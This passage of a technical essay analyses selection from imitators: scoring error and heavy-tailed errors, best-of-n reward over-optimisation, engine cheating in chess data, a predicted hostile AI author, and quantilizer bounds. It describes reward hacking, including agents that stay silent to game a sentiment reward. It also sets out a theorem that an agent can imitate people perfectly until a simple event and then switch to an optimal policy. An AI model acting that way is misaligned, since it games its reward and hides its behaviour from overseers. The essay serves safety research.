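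Strongly superhuman results may have the same problem, because the threshold for them is by definition above anything people have achieved. If chance plays a large part in the result, the runs that pass may come mainly from people who took large risks.

### How much of a high score is real

Errors in scoring can be treated much like luck. Suppose the score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of it. Let both be normal with an average of zero and standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. We want the average true value of outputs with a given score. Choose a number ρ such that V − ρU is uncorrelated with U:

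Cov(V − ρU, U) = σ_V² − ρ(σ_V² + σ_X²) = 0, so ρ = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²).

V − ρU is uncorrelated with the score U. Because V and U are jointly normal, this difference is also independent of U, so it averages zero at every score. The average true value at score U is therefore ρU, so on average a fraction ρ of the selected score is real.

A filter with selection cost L has its threshold at about √(2L) standard deviations of U, and the standard deviation of U is σ_V/√ρ. Multiplying the threshold by ρ gives

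true gain ≈ σ_V·√(2ρL).

Without scoring errors, the gain would be σ_V·√(2L). Scoring errors lower the gain in true value as much as reducing the amount of selection from L to ρL would, but the inherited guarantee still weakens by the full factor of 1/p.

For example, suppose the quality of essays has a standard deviation of 10 marks and so does the examiner's error, so ρ is one half. The top one in a million essays score about 70 marks above the average, and 35 of those marks come from quality. A perfect examiner would find essays that good by keeping roughly the top one in a thousand. Averaging the marks of four examiners whose errors are independent raises ρ to 0.8 and the gain in quality to 44 marks, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the examiners share.

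### Errors with heavier tails

Kwa and colleagues showed in their Theorem 1 that heavy-tailed scores allow huge averages at almost no divergence. They also study how the true value V changes when a filter keeps only outputs whose score U is above a threshold t. With normal errors, V keeps rising as t increases.

Theorems 5 and 6 both assume that an output's true value V and its scoring error X are independent. Theorem 5 covers errors that are heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, meaning that a very large sum of two independent errors is nearly always due to one very large error. If the tail of V is also sufficiently lighter than the tail of X, the average true value of the kept outputs returns to the average before selection as the threshold t rises. Theorem 6 covers errors for which Pr(X > t+1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, which holds for normal errors but not exponential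 ones. In that case, if V has no upper limit, its average among the kept outputs grows without limit as t rises.

The difference comes from how much we can infer about V from a high score. An output with true value v passes if its error exceeds t − v, so the filter multiplies its probability by a factor proportional to Pr(X > t − v). For a Pareto error with a large t, this chance is almost the same for every ordinary v, because the tail thins so slowly that it is nearly flat over a short distance. The filter then selects outputs with huge errors, almost regardless of their quality. For a normal error, the chance depends more strongly on v as t rises.

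Exponential errors fall between the cases the two theorems cover. If the average error is s, then Pr(X > t − v) is proportional to e^(v/s) once t is high, so raising t further does not increase the advantage of good outputs over bad ones. If V is normal, its average among the kept outputs levels off at σ_V²/s.

The table gives the average true value of the kept outputs when V is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

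| Scoring error | Top 10% | Top 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 2.67 | 3.37 | 4.95 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.24 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.50 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

With Pareto-distributed scoring error, true value peaks at about 0.84 when the filter keeps roughly the top fifth, and falls as selection gets stricter.

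Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version of this classification for true values that have a maximum, such as whether an answer is correct. With normal errors, the true value of the best-scoring outputs approaches the maximum. With exponential-tailed errors it plateaus, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the starting average, though this can happen very late. Their simulations included errors from a Student's t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed but close to normal. True value was still increasing at n = 512 in that case, although under the theorem it must eventually fall.

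The tail of V also affects how well selection works. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier results in which selection stayed useful when the true goal had a heavier tail than the error, but became useless and then harmful as the error's tail grew heavier relative to the goal's. If real quality is as heavy-tailed as some studies of human performance suggest, a very high score is better evidence of quality than the table implies.

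### What scores from real models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two *reward models*, which are trained to predict how people would rate a text. They used a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random sequences and Starling's scores on the written texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail but a standard estimate of the tail was consistent with a light one.

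Random samples show little of the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. The search found no sequences like those in Theorem 1, which score high enough to raise the average a lot with little divergence, but it covered only part of the possible sequences.

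These measurements describe the score U, whereas the theorems concern the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since the sum of two heavy-tailed variables is seldom light-tailed. But 16,000 samples reach only about 14 bits into the tail and cannot show that the error's tail is lighter than exponential all the way up, and the table shows how much depends on that.

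The more serious doubt is about independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example with normal true values in which the error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with a V between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every V. Very high scores nevertheless come almost entirely from the middle range, so the average true value of what passes can't exceed about 1. (They put the limit at 0, but normal errors favour the top of that range, so it works out at 1.)

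Gui and colleagues show that if scoring errors are normally distributed but largest for the worst outputs, strict selection can do worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the score still ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 83% of the time.

### Over-optimisation under best-of-n

*Over-optimisation* means that true value falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented it for reward models in 2023. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, their proxy score kept rising with more optimisation, while true performance peaked and then declined. They measured "true" performance with a fixed reward model that stood in for human judgement.

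This result looks inconsistent with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are dependent, because a policy optimised for high error may produce features that people dislike. They also mention that the reward models in the 2023 study may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they measured.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward from best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, in which best-of-n first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68. As n increases towards 4,096, the average falls towards 0.10, because best-of-n almost always selects a rare output that has the highest score but a true reward of 0.10.

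Gui and colleagues use a curve Q(u) to explain why true value can start to fall as n grows. Q(u) is the average true value of outputs at rank u, where u is the fraction of outputs that score lower. The average true value of best-of-n is the average of Q(u) weighted by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the density of the winner's rank. Extra draws can therefore reduce true value only if Q falls somewhere, and the fall has to be near the top to matter at large n. If the score is misleading only in the top 0.1% of outputs, best-of-1,000 picks one of those outputs about 63% of the time, but best-of-10 does so only about 1% of the time, so a test with ten draws would barely reveal the problem.

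For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score are normal, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the two maxima are roughly μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) and μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n). When right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong maximum catches up at

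ln n = (μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²).

They tested reward models on the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had published, and found this combination in 71% of the cases they examined. In one set of school mathematics answers, right answers scored 6.4 on average with a variance of 2.2, and wrong answers scored 2.5 with a variance of 7.5. With these values, the formula gives a crossover at around 120 draws. The crossover may come later in practice, because the wrong answers' scores were skewed towards the low end and so had a shorter upper tail than a normal distribution.

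Accuracy over all problems kept rising, with one reward model going from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the subset of problems that Yano and colleagues singled out because selection eventually failed there. The overall gain averages problems where more draws help and problems where they hurt.

Aminian and colleagues found that the effect of selection depends on the quality of the reward model. They used a 1-billion-parameter language model to write answers and another model to judge their true quality. With a weak reward model, quality declined when n, the number of answers to choose from, was large. Choosing an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen, reduced the decline.

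Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 pairings of model and task, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. With one reward model, correctness peaked with n = 2 answers to choose from and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, including a Starling 7B model, correctness fell with every extra answer drawn, and the losses ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points.

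A reward model can therefore have roughly normal scores on general text and still be harmful on code. Gui and colleagues also used half of the data to predict where limiting the number of draws would help in the other half. The spread of the scores' upper tail predicted this worse than chance, but the average correctness of the top-ranked answers and ordinary ranking accuracy were both excellent predictors. The highest-scoring outputs need to be good, and someone has to check them to find out whether they are. These experiments used at most 32 draws, so they don't test selection beyond about five bits.

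*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the chance of a score above x falls about as fast as e^(−x^θ), for some positive θ, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). Under this assumption, best-of-n avoids the most extreme scores in Theorem 1. The assumption excludes heavier-tailed scores such as lognormal and Pareto, and the bound limits the score without ensuring that any of it reflects skill.

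### The gain per nat that remains

Luck and scoring error can be combined by writing the score as U = S + Z + X, where S is the part that a repeat of the same behaviour would bring back, Z is luck and X is the scorer's error. If all three are normal and independent, the repeatable share is

ρ = σ_S²/(σ_S² + σ_Z² + σ_X²),

and the repeatable gain from a selection cost of L is about σ_S·√(2ρL). Dividing by L gives an average gain per nat of σ_S·√(2ρ/L). This falls as selection becomes stricter even when the score is perfect, and luck and error reduce it further by a factor of √ρ.

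If skill, luck and scoring error have equal variance, ρ is one third. By the formula for the repeatable gain, 20 bits of selection then improve the output about as much as 6.7 bits would with a perfect score and no luck. An imitator needs about 60 bits of selection, instead of 20, for the outputs it keeps to have the skill of a one-in-a-million performance. For a finished text or proof, the luck term Z is zero, so scoring error is the only part besides skill.

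Going from the top one in a thousand to the top one in a million uses 6.9 more nats. In the table, each of those nats adds 0.23 standard deviations of true value if the score is perfect, and 0.16 if it has normal error as large as the spread in true value. Adding an equal amount of luck reduces the gain to 0.13 per nat. With exponential errors, the extra nats add no true value, and with Pareto errors, true value falls slightly. In both cases, the probability of every output that passes still rises a thousandfold.

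A developer can estimate ρ by asking a second, independent judge to score the selected outputs. If the selected essays averaged 70 marks above normal with the first judge and 35 above with the second, about half of the original gain was real. Where luck is involved, the developer can also carry out the selected plan again. If the judges share blind spots, their shared mistakes will look like true value, so rescoring will give an upper estimate of ρ.

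## What produces the most extreme results in an imitator's distribution?

A second judge can confirm that a selected essay is good without knowing who wrote it or how. An imitator's training data may include essays by gifted writers, lucky writers, plagiarists and people who used a program to write for them. The imitator's base distribution therefore mixes essays produced in different ways, and selection changes their proportions.

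Suppose that explanation i accounts for a share wᵢ of ordinary outputs, and that a share pᵢ of those outputs pass the filter. The selection probability is then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

and explanation i accounts for a fraction wᵢpᵢ/p of the outputs that pass. Getting an output through explanation i alone would cost log(1/wᵢ) + log(1/pᵢ), the same kind of sum as for picking a person and then one of that person's attempts. The cost of the whole filter is never higher than the smallest of these sums, because every other explanation only adds to p. If one sum is much smaller than the others, that explanation accounts for nearly everything that passes.

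### Chess games no person could play

Suppose an imitator of online chess players produces whole games, and we keep only those in which one side plays at a level an honest player would reach only once in 10²⁰ games. If every player were honest, that would take 66 bits of selection. But some players secretly copy moves from an engine, a program that plays far better than any person. Suppose this happens in 1 game in 1,000 and those games always pass the filter.

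| Honest games that pass | Cost if everyone were honest | Actual cost | Share of kept games played with an engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 6.5 bits | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 9.0 bits | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 9.8 bits | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | 10.0 bits | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 66.4 bits | 10.0 bits | all but about 1 in 10¹⁷ |

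The selection needed stops rising at 10 bits because the engine games pass however strict the filter is. A program that drew games at random would find one that passes after about a thousand draws instead of 10²⁰. The scores of ordinary games would be little help in predicting this, since the honest games could follow a perfect normal curve and a random sample of 100 games contains no engine game nine times out of ten.

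The figure of 10 bits assumes the imitator plays as well as the engines it imitates, which is doubtful for a network that predicts moves without searching ahead. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) studied such a network, Maia-3, on fast games by people rated above 3,000 on Lichess. Adding an engine's evaluations of the most likely moves cut the prediction error by 18.5%, which suggests the network was missing something these players work out by calculation. It would probably miss much more of what an engine calculates.

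Suppose that reaching the required level takes 40 engine moves in a row, and that the imitator produces each of them 70% of the time when it is copying an engine user. That adds 21 bits, for a total of 31, which is still less than half of the honest player's 66 bits. The number of added bits grows with the length of the game. An imitator that could run an engine itself, as the cheats do, would avoid them.

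### How common cheating is

The rate of 1 game in 1,000 is an assumption, and most published rates count players instead of games. Kenneth Regan, an expert on cheating at the University at Buffalo, told Kotaku that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 entrants cheat in over-the-board tournaments, compared with 1% to 2% online. For its *Chess.com Fair Play Report*, Chess.com studied Titled Tuesday, an online tournament for grandmasters and other titled players. It counted the entrants who did better than a statistical model predicted and subtracted the number expected by chance. The surplus was almost always below 2% of entrants. Over the year to March 2024, the site closed the accounts of 1.1% of entrants for cheating in the event. *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, by TarjeiJS, gives a figure of 0.3% of monthly active users for the whole site.

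Surveys produce higher numbers than Regan's. Schu and Haller, in *Cheating and Doping in Chess*, questioned 1,924 German club players in 2024. Each player answered either a question about cheating or a harmless one, depending on a relative's birthday that only the player knew, so no answer could incriminate anybody. They estimate that 6.2% of players had cheated online in the previous year (confidence interval 3.1% to 9.3%). This is higher than Regan's figure partly because a player has many chances to cheat in a year. The question also covered any unauthorised source of information, not only engines.

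*Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the site analysed about 20 million games a day in the first three months of 2025, or roughly 1.8 billion in total, and closed about 314,000 accounts. If all the closures were for engine use, one engine game per closed account would give a rough rate of 1 in 5,700 games, or 12.5 bits. About six engine games per account would give 1 in 1,000, and twenty would give 1 in 290, or 8.2 bits.

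These figures leave out undetected cheats, who would lower the number of bits further. According to *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures A Month*, 85% of closures follow automatically from conditions that identify inhuman strength or behaviour. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) explains that cheats often use an engine for only a few moves to avoid detection. The assumed 10 bits could be wrong by several bits in either direction, but that is small compared with the gap between 10 and 66.

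### Cheats at the top of the ratings

Even weak selection raises the share of cheats in real data. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* reports what later happened to 674 players who did better than expected at least once during the year. Chess.com closed the accounts of 3.6% of them for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7% of the other 3,666 players. Selecting the 674 takes less than 3 bits and roughly triples the share of known cheats relative to all players.

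High ratings select more strongly for engines. Carlson counted the Lichess accounts in his data that were openly labelled as engines or that the site had flagged for breaking its terms of service. These accounts supplied almost none of the data from club players. Depending on the sample, they supplied 12% to 42% of the data between ratings of 2,800 and 2,900, 59% to 77% between 2,900 and 3,000, and 76% to 98% above 3,000. Only 154 of the 532 accounts above 3,000 belonged to verified humans. An imitator trained on the raw games and asked for 3,100-rated play would mostly be copying engines.

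Extreme outputs can also come from the imitator's own errors when it extrapolates beyond its data. Carlson removed the engines and flagged accounts before training, but a request for extremely strong play can still cause such errors. Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, but its training data group all games above 2,600 together and give them no more weight than a single 100-point band lower down. When Carlson raised the ratings to 3,200 in one middlegame position, the probability of the most likely move dropped from 65% to 27%, a change he thinks the training data cannot support.

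### Authors who are not human

Evan Hubinger and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. To continue a text well, a model has to infer what sort of world would contain that text. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game would most likely have come from top human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a program. As AI systems improve, a model asked for outstanding work of any kind becomes more likely to predict that an AI wrote it.

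They give an early example from a version of GPT-3.5, which wrote a bland article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author straight after the title, it answered "Sophia". The model may have recognised its own prose as machine-written. They also mention that a byline at the end of an article may suggest an AI author, and that this model's later training may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

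Their main worry is a hostile superintelligent AI. Let w be the probability the model assigns to such an AI already existing. The AI could fake any evidence a request mentions, so it would satisfy almost every request. The improbability of this explanation is therefore about log(1/w), however demanding the request is, which comes to 20 bits if w is one in a million. When human authors would satisfy a request with probability below w, the most likely output is the model's prediction of what the hostile AI would write. This can happen even if no such AI exists and the training data contain none of its writing, because the model only needs to assign some probability to one existing.

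*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers several remedies and finds limits to each:

- A developer could ask for research from a world where a disaster has slowed AI progress. That makes future AIs less likely, but leaves the probability that one exists already.
- Training only on older data lowers that probability, at the price of discarding much of what the model could have learned.
- Removing AI-written text from the training data may not help, because a hostile AI could manipulate people into writing what it wants.
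- Splitting a project into many short, separate requests keeps each one plausible. Feeding the answers back in as prompts, as FunSearch does, makes the combined text less and less likely to be human.

The remaining option is to limit how improbable the requested results are. A developer could request increasingly improbable results and stop when they no longer improve, since going further adds risk without adding ability.

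The argument depends on a hostile AI being the most likely explanation, but there are also harmless ones. A text called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could be an April Fools' joke, and the model could also conclude that an improbable opening is just somebody's prompt. Jokes and fiction can satisfy a request that describes the output as brilliant, but they would fail a proof checker, so a filter that measures results removes these explanations and leaves the ones that could produce those results. A model that isn't superintelligent can't produce everything a superintelligence would, but its best guess could still be dangerous to follow, as would advice from a person doing their best to act as a hostile AI would.

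The argument also assumes that models can infer a good deal about an author from a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or other samples of the author's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, a model released two months earlier. This shows that the ability exists and is growing, but not how much a model uses it when it is simply continuing a text.

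Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same problem as filtering. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that this training approximates a Bayesian update of the original model, with the reward as the evidence. The target is the exponentially tilted distribution, in which each explanation's weight is wᵢ times the average of e^(λU) over its outputs. An explanation with high enough scores therefore ends up with most of the weight.

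### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person being imitated. Cohen and colleagues show this with an example. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, while the imitator and the new policy both take it with probability ε/2, for some ε below 1. The divergence of the policy from the imitator is zero, and the divergence of the person from the imitator is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But the divergence of the policy from the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

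Training lets a predictor put a little probability on things the person never does, because this barely increases its loss. For someone who never plagiarises, putting a probability of 1 in 10,000 on plagiarism adds only 0.0001 nats to its loss per essay. A long record of the person's behaviour reduces this misplaced probability only in familiar situations.

### A theorem about new situations

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows how much probability an ideal imitator must waste. Their imitator is a Bayesian predictor that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler hypotheses count for more. Each time a demonstrator acts, the predictor multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program gave to the action, then rescales the weights. Its own prediction is a mixture, the weighted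 average of all the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

The *complexity* K of something is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Let U be the agent's goal, expressed as a score over whole histories, and let E be an event that has never happened in the record. One of the paper's examples of E is that the agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House.

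A policy π* can come as close as we like to the best achievable score, according to the imitator's own forecasts of the world. A short program can find π* by searching through policies if it is given U and a number that determines when to stop.

Now take any program ν in the mixture and build a twin, ν′, that behaves exactly like ν until E happens and follows π* from then on. The twin is longer than the original by at most

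Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(stopping number) + d,

where d is a constant for the search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of ν.

Until E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions, so no amount of data from the demonstrators can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same. The weights of all the programs add up to 1, so when E occurs, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total. Every twin then follows π*. For any sequence of actions a after E, the imitator's probability ξ(a) satisfies

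ξ(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π*(a).

The logarithm of π*(a)/ξ(a) is at most Δ bits for every sequence a. The KL divergence of π* from the imitator is the average of this logarithm under π*, so it is also at most Δ bits.

The switch to π* departs from the imitator by at most Δ, which doesn't depend on how long the task lasts. By contrast, improving every one of many independent steps requires a larger departure the longer the task is. Δ also doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators are, because the only fact about their behaviour that the proof uses is that E has not yet happened.

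More training data helps very little. It rules out more events, so the agent needs a slightly more complicated E. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. E can be as simple as reaching a particular time step. After a million steps, the agent can wait for step 2²⁰, and after a billion it can wait for step 2³⁰, which takes hardly any longer to describe. Until then, it can imitate the demonstrators perfectly and save its whole KL budget.

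Capping how far selection may multiply any sequence's probability worked against jackpots and tilting, but a cap of 2^Δ or more still allows π*. This is because the proof bounds π*(a)/ξ(a) by 2^Δ for every sequence a, not only on average.

Whether this matters for real systems depends on the size of Δ, which nobody has measured and which varies with the programming language. A goal such as "maximise the total reward" is short, but the stopping number is harder to interpret. The ideal imitator also has unlimited computing power. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every continuation is very short, so it would count as simple, but no real network could run it. Real imitators can waste probability only on behaviour they can produce.

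### Saying nothing for a reward

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the unmodified model wrote the student's lines and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 that depended on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply.

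Each agent started from Mixtral, and its design limited its KL divergence from Mixtral to a fixed budget per 256-token conversation. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats (29 bits) and four had 10 nats (14 bits). One of the four was discarded because it had learned too little.

The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher led to an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty lines also left room for more replies, and so for more reward. The agents used much of their budget on the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agents with 10 nats did the same, with moderate success.

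GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the unmodified model's teacher over the 20-nat agents' teacher 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agents' teacher 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the budgets the same. Silent lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token, because a switch in behaviour adds to the divergence only once.

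If an agent adopts a behaviour while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral, that behaviour has a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 or more under Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher stays silent throughout as many as 1 in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent diverges from the real data by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of the model. But nobody counted the real conversations, and the model could have been imitating other text that web pages may include, such as blank worksheets or unfinished scripts that have a speaker's name with nothing after it.

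The experiment supports the claim that an agent can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people rarely show while incurring only a small penalty. But silence is very easy, and the paper acknowledges that its high reward is not what makes it simple. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether near-optimal policies in general have short descriptions, and it provides even less evidence about whether a superhuman plan would incur as small a penalty.

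### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to regularise towards a more cautious imitator, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if a writer chooses between two topics with probabilities of 60% and 40% under one hypothesis, and 50% and 50% under another, the imitator uses 50% and 40%, and asks the writer the remaining 10% of the time. If any hypothesis in the set gives plagiarism zero probability, the imitator never plagiarises.

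As long as the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. A designer can make the probability that the true description is ever excluded as small as desired by widening the set.

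A wider set means more disagreement and more questions. The sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite. If that sum is C, the probability of asking can be 10% or higher at most 1,000·C times, so questions eventually become rare.

Cohen and colleagues could not test this remedy, because computing the cautious imitator exactly is infeasible and they knew of no good approximation. An ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible hypotheses. They also expect the method to limit performance, and describe the goal as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Superhuman results are at least as rare under the cautious imitator as under the person, so getting one takes at least as much selection as it would with the person,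 whereas the ordinary imitator needed less.

### Selection as a short message

A result about quantilizers also shows why short descriptions matter. Up to a constant number of extra bits, c, a quantilizer that picks from the top 2^(−n) of a base distribution does as well as an optimiser that may choose any strategy it can specify in n bits, and vice versa.

The optimiser can match the quantilizer by using a pseudo-random generator that lists draws from the base distribution in a fixed order. About one draw in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2^(−n), so the first 10·2ⁿ draws include at least one of these, except with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The optimiser can specify that draw by its position in the list, which takes about n + 3.3 bits, plus a constant for the generator.

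Conversely, suppose the base distribution gives every strategy with an n-bit description a probability of at least 2^(−(n+c)). The optimiser's best strategy then makes up at least that fraction of the distribution, so the top 2^(−(n+c)) can't contain anything worse. A quantilizer that picks from this top fraction therefore does at least as well as the optimiser.

The argument for the optimiser works for any base distribution that the receiver of the message can sample. If the base distribution is a language model, the receiver needs a copy of the model, or else the constant includes the model's billions of parameters. The argument for the quantilizer requires a much stronger condition, which human behaviour doesn't meet. "Play whatever a deep search recommends" has a description of fixed length, but the probability that an honest player without an engine follows it shrinks with every move.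 A quantilizer over honest human play can therefore be much weaker than the optimiser, and correspondingly safer. If the equivalence held for people, a quantilizer would offer little more protection than a limit on how much an AI may output.

Theorem 1 shows that the condition can hold for an imitator even when it fails for the person being imitated. After a simple unprecedented event, the ideal imitator gives any policy with a short program a probability of at least 2^(−program length), apart from a constant and the complexity of the event. Selecting from this imitator is roughly as powerful as letting an optimiser send a message as long as the program, even if the person could never have carried out the policy.

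This makes superhuman results easier to obtain but also undermines the guarantee. Suppose that a person's record supports a limit of one in a million on some harmful act, and that a result she would achieve once in 10²⁰ attempts appears once in 1,000 draws from her imitator. Dividing one in a million by 1 in 1,000, as the inherited guarantee does, limits the harmful act to 0.1% of the selected outputs. But nearly all of those outputs come from an explanation that her record provides no evidence about. If that explanation involves the harmful act half the time, about half of the selected outputs will too. The 0.1% limit fails because, even before selection, the imitator's probability of the act was 1 in 2,000 rather than one in a million.

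## Does a strongly superhuman result make the inherited guarantee empty?

The 0.1% limit in that example failed because the imitator did harm far more often than the person it was copying. Suppose instead that an imitator reproduces its demonstrators perfectly, including their rarest acts. A filter that keeps a share p of its outputs can then raise the chance of a bad act B to at most P(B)/p. This limit always holds, but it may be too weak to be useful when the results are strongly superhuman.

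### What Taylor proved

Taylor's theorems cover harms of every size, not only single bad events. Give each output y a hidden cost C(y), which is zero or more and which the score leaves out. Nobody knows what any particular output costs, but the demonstrators' outputs cost k on average. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so its expected cost is

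Σ Q(y)·C(y) ≤ Σ (P(y)/q)·C(y) = k/q.

If bad outputs cost 1 and all others cost 0, then k is P(B) and we get the limit P(B)/q.

Taylor also proved that no rule does better when we know nothing else about the cost. For any rule S, let t be the largest factor by which it multiplies the probability of an output. If all the hidden cost came from that one output, which it might, the demonstrators' average cost would still be k, but S's would be t·k. A rule can therefore keep its worst-case average cost to k/q only if t is at most 1/q, and the quantilizer has the highest average score of all the rules that meet this limit.

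Rules that always return a single output do very badly by this measure. A particular thousand-word essay might have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under P, so a program that always returns it multiplies the essay's probability by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Carey points out that some of these rules sound cautious, such as choosing the output with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour.

Carey also combines score and cost into a lower bound on true performance, which is the average score of the kept outputs minus k/q. Suppose essay marks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the examiner misses faults worth 0.1 marks on average in the writers' essays. The table shows what a filter can guarantee.

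| Share kept | Average gain in marks | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Top 10% | 17.5 | 1 | 16.5 |
| Top 2.6% | 23.2 | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| Top 1% | 26.7 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 33.7 | 100 | −66.3 |

The guaranteed gain is highest when the filter keeps about 2.6% of essays, and at that point it equals the filter's threshold. Loosening the filter slightly lets in essays that score just under the threshold. In the worst case this adds no hidden faults, because all of them are already among the kept essays. Loosening therefore helps when the threshold is above the guaranteed gain, and tightening helps when it is below.

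A guaranteed gain of 5σ therefore requires a threshold of at least 5σ, and that threshold is worthwhile only if the demonstrators' average hidden cost is below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ standard deviations. For a guaranteed gain of 10σ, the average hidden cost must be below 7.5 × 10⁻²⁵ standard deviations.

The limits also change when a program uses a quantilizer many times. MIRI mentions that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a program samples from the top 1% of actions on each of ten occasions. If the harms add up, the total is at most 100 times what the demonstrators would have caused. But if a harm requires one particular choice on all ten occasions, its probability can rise by a factor of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. The same can happen when a program selects at every step of a task.

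### How clean the record has to be

If P(B) is one in a million, the limit P(B)/p reaches 1 when the filter keeps one output in a million. If scores are normally distributed, that is a threshold 4.75σ above the mean. The next table gives the largest P(B) that keeps the limit after filtering at or below 1%.

| Threshold on a normal score | Selection probability p | Largest P(B) for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
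| 3σ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5σ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7σ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10σ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁶ |

The most direct evidence about P(B) is a record of people not doing B. Suppose that N independent attempts contain no bad act. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − P(B))^N, which falls to 5% when P(B) is about ln 20/N, or 3/N. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that P(B) is at most 3/N, and that the filtered rate is at most

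3/(N·p).

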